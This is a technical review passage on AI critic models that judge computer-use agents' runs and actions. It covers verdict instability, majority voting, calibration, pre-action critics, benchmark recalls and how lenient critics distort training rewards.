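A run's expected flip rate is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1 and peaks at 50% when $p$ is one half. An overall flip rate of 6–9% could therefore mean that the critic is equally likely to accept or reject 12–18% of the runs and always gives the same verdict on the rest. It could also mean that every run has a 3–5% chance of getting its less common verdict. A developer can find the doubtful runs by asking a few more times only in the first case, because in the second all runs are equally doubtful.

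The text-only studies suggest the first pattern, though the unstable verdicts do not look like pure coin tosses. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, all ten verdicts agreed on 40 of the 50 prompts. On the other ten prompts, pairs of runs disagreed 32% of the time, about the rate expected from a critic that gives one verdict 80% of the time and the other 20%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found an average flip rate of about 14% for two judges on 29 questions, but many questions never produced a flip and others had flip rates close to 50%. Claude Opus 4.8's rate of 91% unanimous runs also fits this pattern.

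Sun and colleagues don't give the distribution for individual runs or define "flip" exactly. If they counted a run as flipped whenever its five verdicts weren't unanimous, a run judged by coin toss would count as flipped 94% of the time, and their figures would imply that only 6–10% of runs are judged that randomly.

### What a majority vote does to a lean

The obvious remedy for a wavering critic is to ask it several times and take the majority verdict. With five answers, the majority accepts a run with probability

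$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

Suppose the critic accepts a failed run 20% of the time. A majority vote over five answers accepts it only 6% of the time, so voting removes most of the error. But if the critic accepts a failed run 60% of the time, the majority vote accepts it 68% of the time with five answers and about 85% with 25. Voting makes whichever verdict the critic already favours more likely, even when that verdict is wrong.

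Suppose a single answer wrongly accepts half of the failed runs 20% of the time and the other half 60% of the time. Overall, a single answer wrongly accepts 40% of the failed runs, and a majority vote of five wrongly accepts 37%. The error rate barely changes because voting helps a great deal on the first half and does harm on the second. Voting still makes the verdicts steadier, lowering the flip rate on these runs from 40% to 27%.

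Andrade and colleagues found much the same with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They sampled eight verdicts for each of the 910 VisualWebArena runs. On the failed runs, 48% of the sampled verdicts were correct, compared with 91% on the successful ones. Errors on the failed runs are so frequent that a majority vote can do little to correct them. The table shows success recall and failure recall, in percent, for a single answer and for a majority vote.

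| Version of the critic | VisualWebArena, single | VisualWebArena, majority | OSWorld, single | OSWorld, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90 / 47 | 92 / 48 | 97 / 63 | 97 / 62 |
| Thinking mode | 90 / 55 | 91 / 55 | 95 / 73 | 95 / 71 |

On failed OSWorld runs, 56% of the sampled verdicts were correct, and taking a majority vote raised that to 62%. The single answer in the table, generated at a temperature of 0, was already correct on 63%, so voting mostly recovered the accuracy lost to random sampling. The same happened in thinking mode, where the sampled verdicts were correct on 65% of failures, the majority on 71% and the single answer on 73%.

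Voting still makes sense when a critic is usually right and the developer wants steadier labels. The critic in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* can run its last scoring steps several times in parallel, and a majority vote decides whether the task succeeded.

### Asking for more than a majority

The eight answers contain more information than a majority vote uses. Andrade and colleagues also treated the share of accepting answers as a probability that the run had succeeded. They fitted a Platt curve and chose a cut-off using 605 labelled runs, then tested both on the other 305.

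Compared with the majority vote, Platt scaling raised failure recall from 40% to 68% and accuracy from 65% to 72%, but lowered success recall from 93% to 77%. Platt scaling keeps the runs in the same order, so in effect a run now needed more than a bare majority of the critic's verdicts to pass.

Among the failed runs, 28% passed the majority vote but missed the stricter cut-off, compared with 16% of the successful runs. Each of these runs must have had at least one answer that differed from the rest. Disagreement among a critic's own answers is therefore a useful but imprecise warning. The Unanimous Prompt Ensemble relies on a similar signal from critics with different prompts.

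The method needs eight answers per run and hundreds of labelled examples from the same kind of task. A badly chosen cut-off also loses much of the benefit. For example, with a cut-off of 0.5 on the fitted probability, failure recall was only 57%. Self-Grounded Verification did better on both recalls with two model calls and no labels. Adding majority voting to it lowered failure recall from 71% to 67%.

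### Errors that come in clusters

How much voting can help depends on whether a critic's errors are scattered or recur on the same cases. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured this for text models that compare two answers. They used a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if every case is equally likely to produce an error and 1 if the judge is always right on some cases and always wrong on the others.

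On LLMBar, a test with deliberately misleading answers, $\rho$ for repeated answers was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

The same correlation connects voting with the flip rate. If $a$ is a critic's accuracy on yes-or-no verdicts, then

$$\text{flip rate} = 2a(1-a)(1-\rho)$$

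A critic that is right 90% of the time and flips 7% of its verdicts, roughly like the best ones on *OSReward*, would have a $\rho$ of about 0.6. Yang and colleagues predict the result of a vote from accuracy and $\rho$ by assuming that difficulty across cases follows a beta distribution. Their formula gives an accuracy of about 91% for a majority vote of five runs of this critic. This rough estimate suggests that running the critic five times per case instead of once would raise accuracy by about one percentage point.

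Combining different models in a panel helps less than the panel's size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine text models carried about as much information as two independent judges, and adding judges beyond the fifth barely helped.

### When the critics are different models

Sun and colleagues also measured agreement among their 27 critics. Among the top critics, Cohen's kappa was about 0.71. If each accepts about half of the runs, two of them disagree on roughly one run in seven, about twice as often as a single critic changes its verdict when asked again.

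Shared mistakes are the bigger problem for voting. The top critics are each wrong on about 11% of runs. If their errors were independent, two critics would both be wrong on about 1% of runs, but a kappa of 0.71 implies about 4%. Choosing models from different companies hardly changes this, since average kappa was 0.73 within model families and 0.71 across them.

A majority vote among the top three critics was about one percentage point more accurate than the best single critic, at several times the cost. Longer reasoning helped about as much, raising GPT-5.5's accuracy from 89.0% at medium reasoning effort to 90.4% at the highest setting.

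Sun and colleagues note that voting brings only a small gain, even though at least one critic in the pool gave the correct verdict for 99% of the runs. A method that always picked the right critic would therefore be nearly perfect. They take this as an argument for weighting critics by confidence instead of counting votes.

The ceiling is less encouraging than it sounds, because opposite biases alone can make it high. With only two possible verdicts, a pool of one critic that accepts everything and one that rejects everything would have a ceiling of 100%, even if neither looked at a screenshot. The benchmark includes a pair close to this. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 99.8% of the successes and GPT-5.2 rejected 92% of the failures, which by themselves guarantee a ceiling of at least 95%. Reaching that ceiling would require picking the right critic for each run, which is about as hard as judging the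 run.

Models can also err in opposite directions on the same runs. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, several critics judged 128 runs that people had also judged. GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected 27 and wrongly accepted one, while every other critic leaned towards acceptance. GPT-5.4 also had the lowest agreement with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.51. A vote among critics with opposite leanings gains little if one is much less accurate than the rest, even though they make different mistakes.

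### CUAAudit and its confidence scores

*CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, March 2026) studied disagreement using older models, which were given less evidence. The critics were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three small open models. Each received the task and the final screenshot, then gave a verdict and a probability that the task was done. The runs came from three sets of desktop tasks: macOSWorld, Windows Agent Arena and OSWorld. The study used the benchmarks' own outcome labels as the reference.

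Kappa between pairs of critics ranged from 0.54, for GPT-4o and LLaVA-v1.5 on Windows, to 0.76, for GPT-4o and Claude on macOS. Accuracy was 82–91% on macOS but 66–75% on Windows. The paper doesn't report success recall and failure recall separately, so we can't tell from it whether these critics were lenient.

GPT-4o and Claude were wrong on 29% and 25% of the Windows tasks, and their verdicts agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.66. Those figures imply that both were wrong on about 18% of the tasks, compared with 7% if their errors were independent. Some of the overlap may come from faulty labels, which mark every critic that judges the run correctly as wrong. All the critics also lack the same evidence when the final screenshot doesn't show whether a setting was saved.

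Sumyk and Kosovan suggest treating disagreement as a sign that a task is ambiguous or needs more evidence. That seems sensible, but because of the shared errors, agreement does not reliably mean that a verdict is correct.

They also report that the two commercial models have well-calibrated confidence. A critic is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the verdicts it states with 80% confidence. They measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for done, 0 for not done), so lower is better. If the critic accepts whenever its probability is above 0.5, every wrong verdict has a squared gap of at least 0.25, so the score can't be lower than a quarter of the error rate.

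For a calibrated critic the limit is higher. A verdict stated with confidence $c$ adds $(1-c)^2$ if it is right and $c^2$ if it is wrong. If it is right with probability $c$, the average is

$$c(1-c)^2 + (1-c)c^2 = c(1-c) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}(1-c)$$

because $c$ is at least one half. Since $1-c$ is the chance of an error, a calibrated critic's score should be no lower than half its error rate, apart from chance variation. The table compares both limits with the published scores for Windows Agent Arena.

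| Critic | Accuracy | Lowest possible score | Lowest if calibrated | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.073 | 0.145 | 0.091 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.099 |
| InternVL-2-8B | 69% | 0.078 | 0.155 | 0.142 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 68% | 0.080 | 0.160 | 0.167 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 66% | 0.085 | 0.170 | 0.159 |

All fifteen scores in the paper are above the lower limit, so they are mathematically possible. But eight are too low for a calibrated critic, including those of GPT-4o and Claude on both Windows and OSWorld. To score 0.091 on Windows, GPT-4o would have to average at most 56% confidence in its wrong verdicts, even if it was completely certain of every correct one. A developer could then correct nearly all its mistakes by reversing its low-confidence verdicts, which is hard to believe of a model that is wrong on 29% of the tasks.

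The paper doesn't say which cut-off it used, so a value other than 0.5 might explain the scores. The published spreads are also puzzling. With a cut-off of 0.5, the paper's formula implies a standard deviation of at least 0.10 for GPT-4o's squared errors on Windows, but the paper gives 0.006. Until someone explains these figures, *CUAAudit* is poor evidence on the critics' confidence, though it is still usable evidence on how much they agree.

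Andrade and colleagues' results are also a reason not to rely on a critic's stated confidence. Fitting a Platt curve to Gemini 2.5 Flash's own confidence ratings improved failure recall far less than fitting one to the share of accepting answers.

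## Judging a single action before it is carried out

A critic that judges a click in advance has to predict its effect from the current screen and the proposed action, whereas a critic of finished runs can look for the result on the screen. Developers accept this added difficulty because some mistakes can't be undone. *Look Before You Leap* (Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced such a critic for graphical interfaces, gives the example of an agent that had to rename an audio recording and was about to press the delete button. A critic that waited for the next screen would notice the mistake only after the file was deleted.

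GUI-Critic-R1 is a 7-billion-parameter critic model trained on about 6,000 examples from phones. It describes the screen, predicts the likely result of the action, gives a verdict and suggests a better action if it rejects the first one. On AndroidWorld, it raised an agent's success rate from 22.4% to 27.6%, which is about six more tasks out of 116. With three general-purpose models in the same role, the success rates were between 20.7% and 23.2%.

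### A click on the wrong menu

A proposed action usually includes a sentence stating what the agent means to do and a command with pixel coordinates, and the two may not match. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that needed to open a website's Sales menu. The agent wrote that it would click on that menu, but its coordinates pointed to the Catalog icon next to it.

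GUI-Critic-R1 approved a click at coordinates that would have opened the wrong part of the site. It relied on a misleading sentence that stated the plan, and predicted that the click would succeed. The critics in *OSReward* may have relied on agents' reports in a similar way, but those reports described past work.

Lee and colleagues' critic, part of a system called HIVIG, caught the error. The system first draws a red X on the screenshot at the click's coordinates. The critic is then prompted to read the text or icon directly under the centre of the X, name the elements around it, and compare what it found with the agent's sentence. The critic found Catalog under the X and reported a mismatch between intention and command.

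During training, Lee and colleagues also hid the agent's sentence in 30% of the examples, so that the model couldn't always rely on it. Both the X and the hiding helped an agent running on Qwen3-VL-32B. Without the X, the agent's success rate fell from 25.3% to 20.8% on web tasks and from 51.5% to 46.4% on phone tasks. When the sentence was never hidden in training, the rate fell only on phone tasks, to 47.1%.

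### Scores on OS-Critic Bench

*OS-Oracle* includes OS-Critic Bench, a test set for this kind of judgment. It has 738 actions, of which 438 are from phones, 152 from desktops and 148 from the web. Wu and colleagues took tasks and screenshots from existing datasets and had Qwen2.5-VL-7B propose one action for each screen. Human experts then decided whether each action would advance the task, and an action could count as correct even if it differed from the one in the original recording.

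The paper reports accuracy and F1 but not the two recalls. They can be worked out, because Wu and colleagues balanced right and wrong actions one to one. With $a$ for accuracy and $F_1 = 2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$,

$$\text{success recall} = \frac{F_1(1-a)}{1-F_1}, \qquad \text{failure recall} = 2a - \text{success recall}$$

Here the two recalls are for right and wrong actions. All figures are percentages, and the recalls could be off by about three points if the split between right and wrong actions is slightly uneven.

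| Critic | Accuracy | F1 | Success recall | Failure recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.2 | 67.9 | 67 | 69 |
| OS-Oracle-7B | 68.0 | 72.8 | 86 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.6 | 70.2 | 76 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.9 | 67.0 | 67 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 62.2 | 67.4 | 78 | 46 |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 59.5 | 68.8 | 89 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.3 | 66.2 | 82 | 35 |
| SE-WSM-7B | 48.9 | 16.8 | 10 | 88 |
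| Accepts everything | 50.0 | 66.7 | 100 | 0 |

None of these critics performs well. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have no clear bias towards accepting or rejecting actions, but each misjudges about a third of them. The other general-purpose models in the table are biased towards acceptance, and two of the three trained critics are more biased towards it than GPT-4o. The third, SE-WSM-7B from the SEAgent project, rejects nearly every action.

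F1 is a poor measure here because it favors critics that readily accept actions. A critic that accepts every action has an F1 of 66.7%, above Qwen2.5-VL-7B and slightly below GPT-4o. GUI-Critic-R1 has a higher F1 than GPT-5 even though it accepts 70% of the wrong actions.

GPT-4o's mistakes include approving actions that clearly conflict with the instruction. In one AndroidWorld run, the user wanted a calendar event at 17:00, but the agent had set the clock to 18:00 and was about to press OK. GPT-4o approved the click because pressing OK confirms the selected time. OS-Oracle-7B flagged the wrong time.

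### Manufacturing mistakes

Training a critic takes many wrong actions, but public recordings mostly show people doing things correctly. Wu and colleagues therefore turned correct steps into about 150,000 wrong ones, of four types:

- **Failed operations.** The agent types before clicking into the text field, repeats a click that has already worked, or scrolls when the page can't move any further.
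- **Failure to recover.** The pipeline inserts a screen from a similar-looking recording, as if the agent had ended up in the wrong place, and counts every action except "back" as wrong.
- **Bad timing at the end.** The agent stops before the task is finished or continues after it is done.
- **Wrong element.** The action is of the right type, but the agent applies it to a different button or field on the same screen.

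GPT-4o then wrote an explanation for each example. For the wrong actions, the prompt told it what the mistake was.

That hint seems to matter. In a smaller experiment, Wu and colleagues trained one model on manufactured mistakes and another on actions that GPT-4o had picked out as wrong. By the same calculation as in the table, the first model caught about 30% of the wrong actions in the benchmark and the second caught 19%. GUI-Critic-R1's training data may have a related weakness, because Wanyan and colleagues kept only examples on which GPT-4o agreed with the label. This removes the wrong actions that GPT-4o would have approved.

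The manufactured mistakes were not enough by themselves. OS-Oracle-7B began as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which caught 35% of wrong actions and accepted 82% of correct ones. Supervised training on the full dataset mainly made it more lenient, since it then accepted 92% of correct actions but still caught only about 34% of wrong ones. Reinforcement learning on the same examples raised the share of wrong actions it caught to 50%.

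The reward in that second stage has three parts:

$$R = 0.9\,R_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{consistency}}$$

The consistency term addresses contradictions between the critic's explanation and its verdict, which Wu and colleagues noticed during training. In one case, the critic wrote that pressing "Get started" in a recording app would not help, then answered that it would. To compute the term, a program counts approving words such as "valid" and disapproving words such as "incorrect" in the explanation. If the counts are equal, a small language model judges whether the explanation approves of the action. The critic earns the reward when the result matches its verdict.

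Adding the consistency term raised the share of verdicts that matched their explanations from 90.5% to 99.6%. Accuracy did not improve (66.1% without the term, 65.3% with it). The term makes the explanations fit the verdicts, but a lenient critic can satisfy it by writing lenient explanations.

### What the verdicts do for an agent

Wu and colleagues also let critics intervene while agents worked. When the critic rejected an action, the agent had to propose another, with at most three attempts per step. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

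| Agent | Benchmark | No critic | OS-Oracle-7B | GUI-Critic-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | OSWorld | 29.2 | 31.0 | 24.2 | 28.5 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | AndroidWorld | 31.6 | 33.6 | 31.0 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | OSWorld | 5.0 | 11.6 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | AndroidWorld | 22.4 | 31.9 | 29.4 | 24.0 |

OS-Oracle-7B helped every time, but the gain for UI-TARS on OSWorld was only about seven of 369 tasks. The other two critics made UI-TARS worse on both benchmarks. They also gave the agent extra attempts, so the extra attempts alone can't explain OS-Oracle's gains.

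Wu and colleagues attribute the small gains for UI-TARS to its limited ability to follow instructions, which keeps it from using the critic's feedback. The gains may also be small because a better agent takes fewer wrong actions for the critic to catch and more right ones that the critic could reject by mistake.

Suppose an agent gets 900 of 1,000 steps right. At the recall rates measured on OS-Critic Bench, GPT-4o would reject about 200 of the right actions and catch 46 of the 100 wrong ones, so four out of five interruptions would be mistakes. OS-Oracle-7B would reject about 130 right actions and catch 50 wrong ones. The real rates depend on the agent and the task, but even a fairly accurate critic can do more harm than good if it interrupts too often.

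### HIVIG and its history summary

Lee and colleagues tested critics on web tasks (WebArenaLite-v2), phone tasks (AndroidLab) and desktop tasks (WindowsAgentArena). The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed by two agents. In the second and third rows, a model scored two candidate actions and the agent carried out the higher-scoring one. In the next three rows, critics explained their objections and let the agent revise its action.

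| Help for the agent | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.0 |
| Scores, OpenCUA prompt | 41.0 | 32.4 |
| Scores, SEAgent prompt | 40.9 | 29.7 |
| Prompted critic, Qwen3-VL-32B | 41.2 | 32.5 |
| Prompted critic, Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.9 | 29.2 |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 36.1 | 32.4 |
| HIVIG | 50.4 | 38.3 |

No other method helped Gemini 3 Flash on average, and GUI-Critic-R1 lowered its score by more than five points. HIVIG improved both agents, but it does more than judge actions. Before the agent plans each step, HIVIG compares the last two screenshots and notes whether the previous action worked, which makes the agent less likely to repeat a click that did nothing. It also updates a short summary of what the agent has achieved.

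Lee and colleagues tested the verdicts and the summary separately and together on the web benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash completed 30.5% of the tasks alone, 35.1% with only the verdicts, 42.9% with only the summary, and 45.5% with both. Qwen3-VL-32B completed 13.0%, 21.4%, 23.4%, and 25.3% in the same four conditions.

The summary alone produces more than four-fifths of the total gain for each agent. Adding verdicts gained Gemini another 2.6 points (four of the 154 tasks) and Qwen another 1.9 (three tasks). Verdicts help more without a summary, especially for Qwen, so the two parts prevent some of the same failures. The model that writes the summary needs no special training, since Qwen did just as well when an off-the-shelf Qwen3-VL-32B wrote it.

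The other critics in the table had no such summary. So, at least on web tasks, HIVIG's lead over them is mostly evidence that keeping a record of progress helps, and only weak evidence that its verdicts are better.

### Most wrong actions get through

HIVIG's critic is very lenient. Lee and colleagues tested it on OS-Critic Bench and reported that it wrongly rejects 1.9% of correct actions, that 89.7% of its rejections are right (its negative predictive value), and that its F1 is 71.4%. They call it a "conservative, high-precision filter". They don't report what share of wrong actions it catches, but that share can be calculated from these figures.

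Let $P$ be the number of right actions among the 738. The critic wrongly rejects $0.019P$ of them. If those make up 10.3% of its rejections, it correctly rejects

$$\frac{0.897}{0.103} \times 0.019P \approx 0.165P$$

wrong actions. Its accuracy on the benchmark is 59.3%, so

$$0.981P + 0.165P \approx 0.593 \times 738$$

This gives about 382 right actions and 356 wrong ones. The critic caught about 63 of the wrong ones, or 18%. With these counts, the F1 for right actions is 71.4%, which matches the published figure. If the published F1 were for wrong actions instead, the critic would have caught 59% of them and its accuracy would have been close to 80%.

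HIVIG's critic accepted more than four in five wrong actions, a larger share than GUI-Critic-R1 did. Its approval is very weak evidence that an action is right, since 56% of the actions it approved were right, compared with about 52% of all the actions.

Its rejections are more informative, but the 89.7% depends on the benchmark's even mix of right and wrong actions. With an agent that gets 900 of 1,000 steps right, the same critic would wrongly reject about 17 right actions and correctly reject about 18 wrong ones, so only half of its rejections would be correct. That is still far better than GPT-4o's one in five and, because the critic also rejects few actions overall, may explain why HIVIG's verdicts don't hold agents back.

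Lee and colleagues argue for judging actions in advance because many, such as sending an email or deleting a file, can't be undone. A critic that misses most wrong actions offers little protection against irreversible mistakes. However, the benchmark doesn't report irreversible actions separately. The wrong actions in the benchmark also come from an older and weaker agent than the two that HIVIG assisted, so the critic's failure recall could be higher or lower with those two agents.

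The training data may be part of the problem, because a critic can't learn to spot mistakes reliably if many of its examples of mistakes look fine to people. Lee and colleagues had a model alter correct actions in 12 ways, from near misses to clicks on elements that don't exist. When three of the researchers compared 50 of the altered actions with the originals, without knowing which was which, their majority choice matched the intended label only 72% of the time. A second model filtered the examples before training, but its judgments matched the human majority's in only 77% of cases.

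### Ranking instead of rejecting

Leniency matters less when a critic only has to choose among several actions. In *GAIA* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the agent proposes eight actions for each step. The critic answers "correct" or "wrong" without writing out any reasoning, and the agent carries out the action with the highest probability of "correct". If the critic's bias raises all eight probabilities without changing their order, the choice stays the same.

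Wang and colleagues trained a critic on actions that models actually proposed, including their mistakes. They had two versions of UI-TARS work through recorded phone tasks and compared each proposed action with the recording, which produced about 270,000 examples, half of them mistakes. They then collected more actions from agents guided by this critic and trained a second critic on the larger set.

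On AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone tasks, the first critic raised UI-TARS 1.5's share of correct steps from 55.8% to 64.5% when the agent received only the overall goal, and the second critic raised it to 65.6%. GPT-4o's share rose from 13.2% to 17.0% with the first critic and to 18.8% with the second. For UI-TARS 1.0, the second critic was slightly worse than the first.

These results only measure matches with a recording, so they don't show whether the agent would complete more tasks. The labels can also mark a click on the wrong button as correct, because they accept any click within 14% of the screen's size from the recorded one, and a neighbouring button is often closer than that. A critic trained on these labels may not learn to catch errors like the click on Catalog.

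Ranking also can't help when all the candidates are bad. If GAIA's critic rejects all eight, the agent carries out the first one anyway. The method can therefore improve an agent's average step, but it has no way to stop a dangerous one.

### Does it help to see the result?

Other critics judge an action after it has been carried out, by comparing the screens before and after it. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used such a critic in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* to clean up training data for agents. It agreed with human reviewers on 90.6% of a sample of 200 steps, compared with 68% accuracy for the best critics on OS-Critic Bench.

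The same study provides evidence against the obvious explanation, that seeing the result made the difference. Bu and colleagues also used a critic that saw only the screen before the action, and it agreed with the reviewers 88.7% of the time. Its F1 was also 88.7%, and the two figures can be equal only if correct acceptances and correct rejections were equally common, at about 44% of the steps each. The critic was therefore not approving everything, and it would have caught about 80% of the wrong steps even if all its mistakes were wrong acceptances.

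But the reviewers answered a different question for each critic. For the critic that saw only the current screen, they judged whether the action was a reasonable plan. For the critic that also saw the next screen, they looked at that screen too and judged whether the action had been carried out correctly. A reasonable plan with slightly wrong coordinates might pass the first test and fail the second. The difference between the two percentages therefore doesn't measure how much the second screenshot helps, and neither percentage is directly comparable with results on OS-Critic Bench.

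In *CUARewardBench*, GLM-4.5V accepted more than half of the bad actions even when it saw the screens before and after each one. The screenshot taken afterward can show that a click opened the Catalog page, but whether opening that page was a good idea depends on the rest of the task.

Qian (2026), in *VisCritic*, comes closer to isolating the effect of the second screenshot. VisCritic is a trained critic that passes both screenshots through the same image encoder, which turns each small patch $i$ of the screen into a list of numbers. It subtracts the earlier list $F_{t,i}$ from the later one and gives more weight to the patches that changed most:

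$$\Delta_i = F_{t+1,i} - F_{t,i}, \qquad v = \sum_i \alpha_i \Delta_i, \qquad \alpha_i \propto e^{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert / \beta}$$

The learned constant $\beta$ controls how much extra weight large changes receive. The critic combines these differences with the text of the action and the instruction, then estimates whether the action succeeded.

Qian compared VisCritic with a critic that had the same final layers but worked from written descriptions of the expected changes. VisCritic's F1 was 84.6%, against 66.2% for the text version. The gap was widest for changes that are hard to put into words, such as a button lighting up (84.3% against 58.3%).

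The result suggests that the second screenshot helps a critic judge whether an action worked. But Qian generated the training labels automatically, for instance by replacing the second screenshot with one from a different run and labelling the pair a failure. If the test examples came from the same process, they favour a critic that compares images.

The benefit to agents was smaller. On its own, an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL averaged 27.2% across four benchmarks. It averaged 31.0% when GUI-Critic-R1 judged its actions in advance and 32.6% when VisCritic checked them afterwards, though it did slightly better with GUI-Critic-R1 on OSWorld. For the ShowUI agent, removing the check after each action lowered success on AndroidWorld from 24.8% to 21.4%, but that test had only 34 tasks, so the difference is about one task.

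VisCritic can also miss small changes, such as a counter going from 3 to 4, and moving advertisements can cause errors. Because the comparison happens after the action, even a perfect one could not stop an agent from pressing delete.

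## Using verdicts to choose training data and give rewards

A wrong verdict on a single click affects one task, but an agent trained on verdicts can learn the critic's mistakes and repeat them on later tasks.

Developers commonly train agents on verdicts in two ways. The simpler way is to run an agent on many tasks, keep the trajectories that the critic accepts, and fine-tune the agent to imitate them. The other is reinforcement learning, which turns each verdict into a reward, usually 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Here rejections also train the agent, by making it less likely to repeat what it did.

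*OS-Genesis* (2025), an earlier project with the same first author as *OSReward*, is an early example of the first approach. An agent first clicks around in an application, and a model then writes instructions that fit what happened. An agent carries out these instructions, and a prompted model scores each run from 1 to 5. Runs with higher scores are more likely to enter the training set. NNetNav, by Murty, Zhu and colleagues (2025), also lets the agent explore first and labels the runs afterwards. A prompted language model then scores how well each run fits its label.

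Nearly half of the runs that NNetNav's critic accepted in AgentRewardBench had failed. NNetNav's own training data was probably cleaner, because a model wrote the instructions to fit the runs, and a run is likely to satisfy an instruction written that way.

### What gets past the filter

The OSWorld results of Andrade and colleagues show how many failures a lenient critic can let into a training set. Their agent succeeded on 22% of the tasks, and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash critic recognised 97% of the successes and 63% of the failures. Out of 1,000 such runs, the critic would keep 213 of the 220 successes and 289 of the 780 failures, so 57% of the 502 runs it kept would be failures.

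With Self-Grounded Verification, in which the critic first writes down how people usually do the task, the recalls were 92% and 81%. The critic would then keep about 350 runs, 42% of them failures. That is 11 fewer successes and 140 fewer failures than it would keep without this step.

Both filters still improve on the raw data, where 78% of the runs are failures. The effect is easiest to see in odds, meaning failures per success:

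$$\text{odds after filtering} = \text{odds before filtering} \times \frac{1 - \text{failure recall}}{\text{success recall}}$$

The standard critic multiplies the odds by 0.38 and the improved one by 0.21, regardless of the agent's success rate. Because these factors are fixed, the outcome depends heavily on how good the agent already is. The table applies the same recalls to agents of different strength.

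| Agent's success rate | Failures, no filter | Failures kept by the standard critic | Failures kept with Self-Grounded Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 88% of 400 runs | 80% of 227 runs |
| 22% | 78% | 57% of 502 runs | 42% of 351 runs |
| 50% | 50% | 28% of 670 runs | 17% of 555 runs |
| 80% | 20% | 9% of 850 runs | 5% of 774 runs |

Filtering produces the worst data for weak agents, which have the most to learn. The table also understates the share of failures in strong agents' filtered data, because it holds the recalls constant, whereas the same critic missed more of the better agent's failures on VisualWebArena. With the recalls measured there, failures would make up about 48% of the accepted runs for the two weaker agents and 40% for the better one. If the critic had judged the better agent's runs as well as it judged the others, that agent's share would have been 34%.

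### Which mistake costs more

For imitation, wrong acceptances usually do more damage than wrong rejections. Reinforcement learning is less simple. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Themis*, work through a case in which the agent can produce only one good run and one bad run. Let $p$ be the probability of the good run, $\rho$ the critic's success recall and $\alpha$ the share of failures it accepts. The average reward is

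$$\rho p + \alpha(1-p) = \alpha + (\rho - \alpha)\,p$$

so training raises $p$ with a strength proportional to $\rho - \alpha$. For the two critics above, that difference is 0.60 and 0.73.

Li and colleagues use this model to argue for critics that make few wrong acceptances. But the update formula weights both errors equally, since a one-point rise in $\alpha$ lowers the result as much as a one-point fall in $\rho$. A harsh critic with a success recall of 63% and a failure recall of 97% would also score 0.60.

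The two errors are no longer equally serious when there is more than one way to fail. Suppose the critic accepts every run that buys the first lamp on the page, because the order confirmation looks fine, but only 97% of the runs that first sort by price. Buying the first lamp then earns a higher average reward, so training pushes the agent towards it. Wrongly rejecting good runs is often less serious. If the critic always rejects runs that use a price filter, the agent learns to sort the list instead, which also works.

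*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical study of noisy rewards, examines whether learning collapses beyond some level of noise, and warns that AI-generated supervision can contain systematic biases as well as random errors. In the simple formula, learning stops when $\rho = \alpha$, and training makes the model worse when $\alpha$ is larger. A critic's $\alpha$ can exceed its $\rho$ for one kind of failure even when its overall recalls look good.

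Several studies use GRPO, a training method that compares each attempt's reward with the average over several attempts at the same task. If an agent fails all four attempts and the critic rejects them all, the agent learns nothing from that task. If the critic instead has a 37% chance of accepting each failure, there is an 82% chance that it accepts some and rejects others, and training then favours the accepted failures. If the chance of accepting each failure is 19%, the chance of a mixed result is 57%.

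Wrong rejections become a bigger problem than wrong acceptances when successes are rare. If an agent succeeds in 20 of 1,000 runs and a strict critic accepts 30% of those successes, only six are left to learn from. Wrong rejections also do more damage when the critic rejects the only route that works, or when the agent already succeeds often. At a success rate of 90%, the critic with Self-Grounded Verification would wrongly reject 72 of 1,000 runs and wrongly accept 19. In reinforcement learning, each of those 72 rejections would discourage something the agent did right.

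### Training agents with different critics

OS-Themis, released in March 2026, is a critic designed to make few wrong acceptances. It splits a run into milestones, the intermediate results the task requires. For the lamp, these might be a list sorted by price, the cheapest lamp in the cart and an order confirmation. One model call picks the steps to check and writes down what should have happened at each. A second uses the screenshots just before and after each of those steps to judge whether the expected result occurred. A third looks for gaps in the list, such as a missing check that the order went through, and can send it back for revision. The last call reads the whole record and gives the verdict.

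Li and colleagues tested this design on 1,409 runs from phones, desktops and the web, labelled by scripted checkers. Adding the third call reduced the share of failures that OS-Themis accepted from about 15% to 6%, but also lowered success recall from 88% to 82%. When the prompt asked that call for suggestions instead of flaws, OS-Themis accepted about 11% of failures, so prompt wording again affected how lenient the critic was. Without the last call, a run passed only if every milestone did, and success recall fell to 5% because agents often make mistakes and recover, which a simple checklist penalises.

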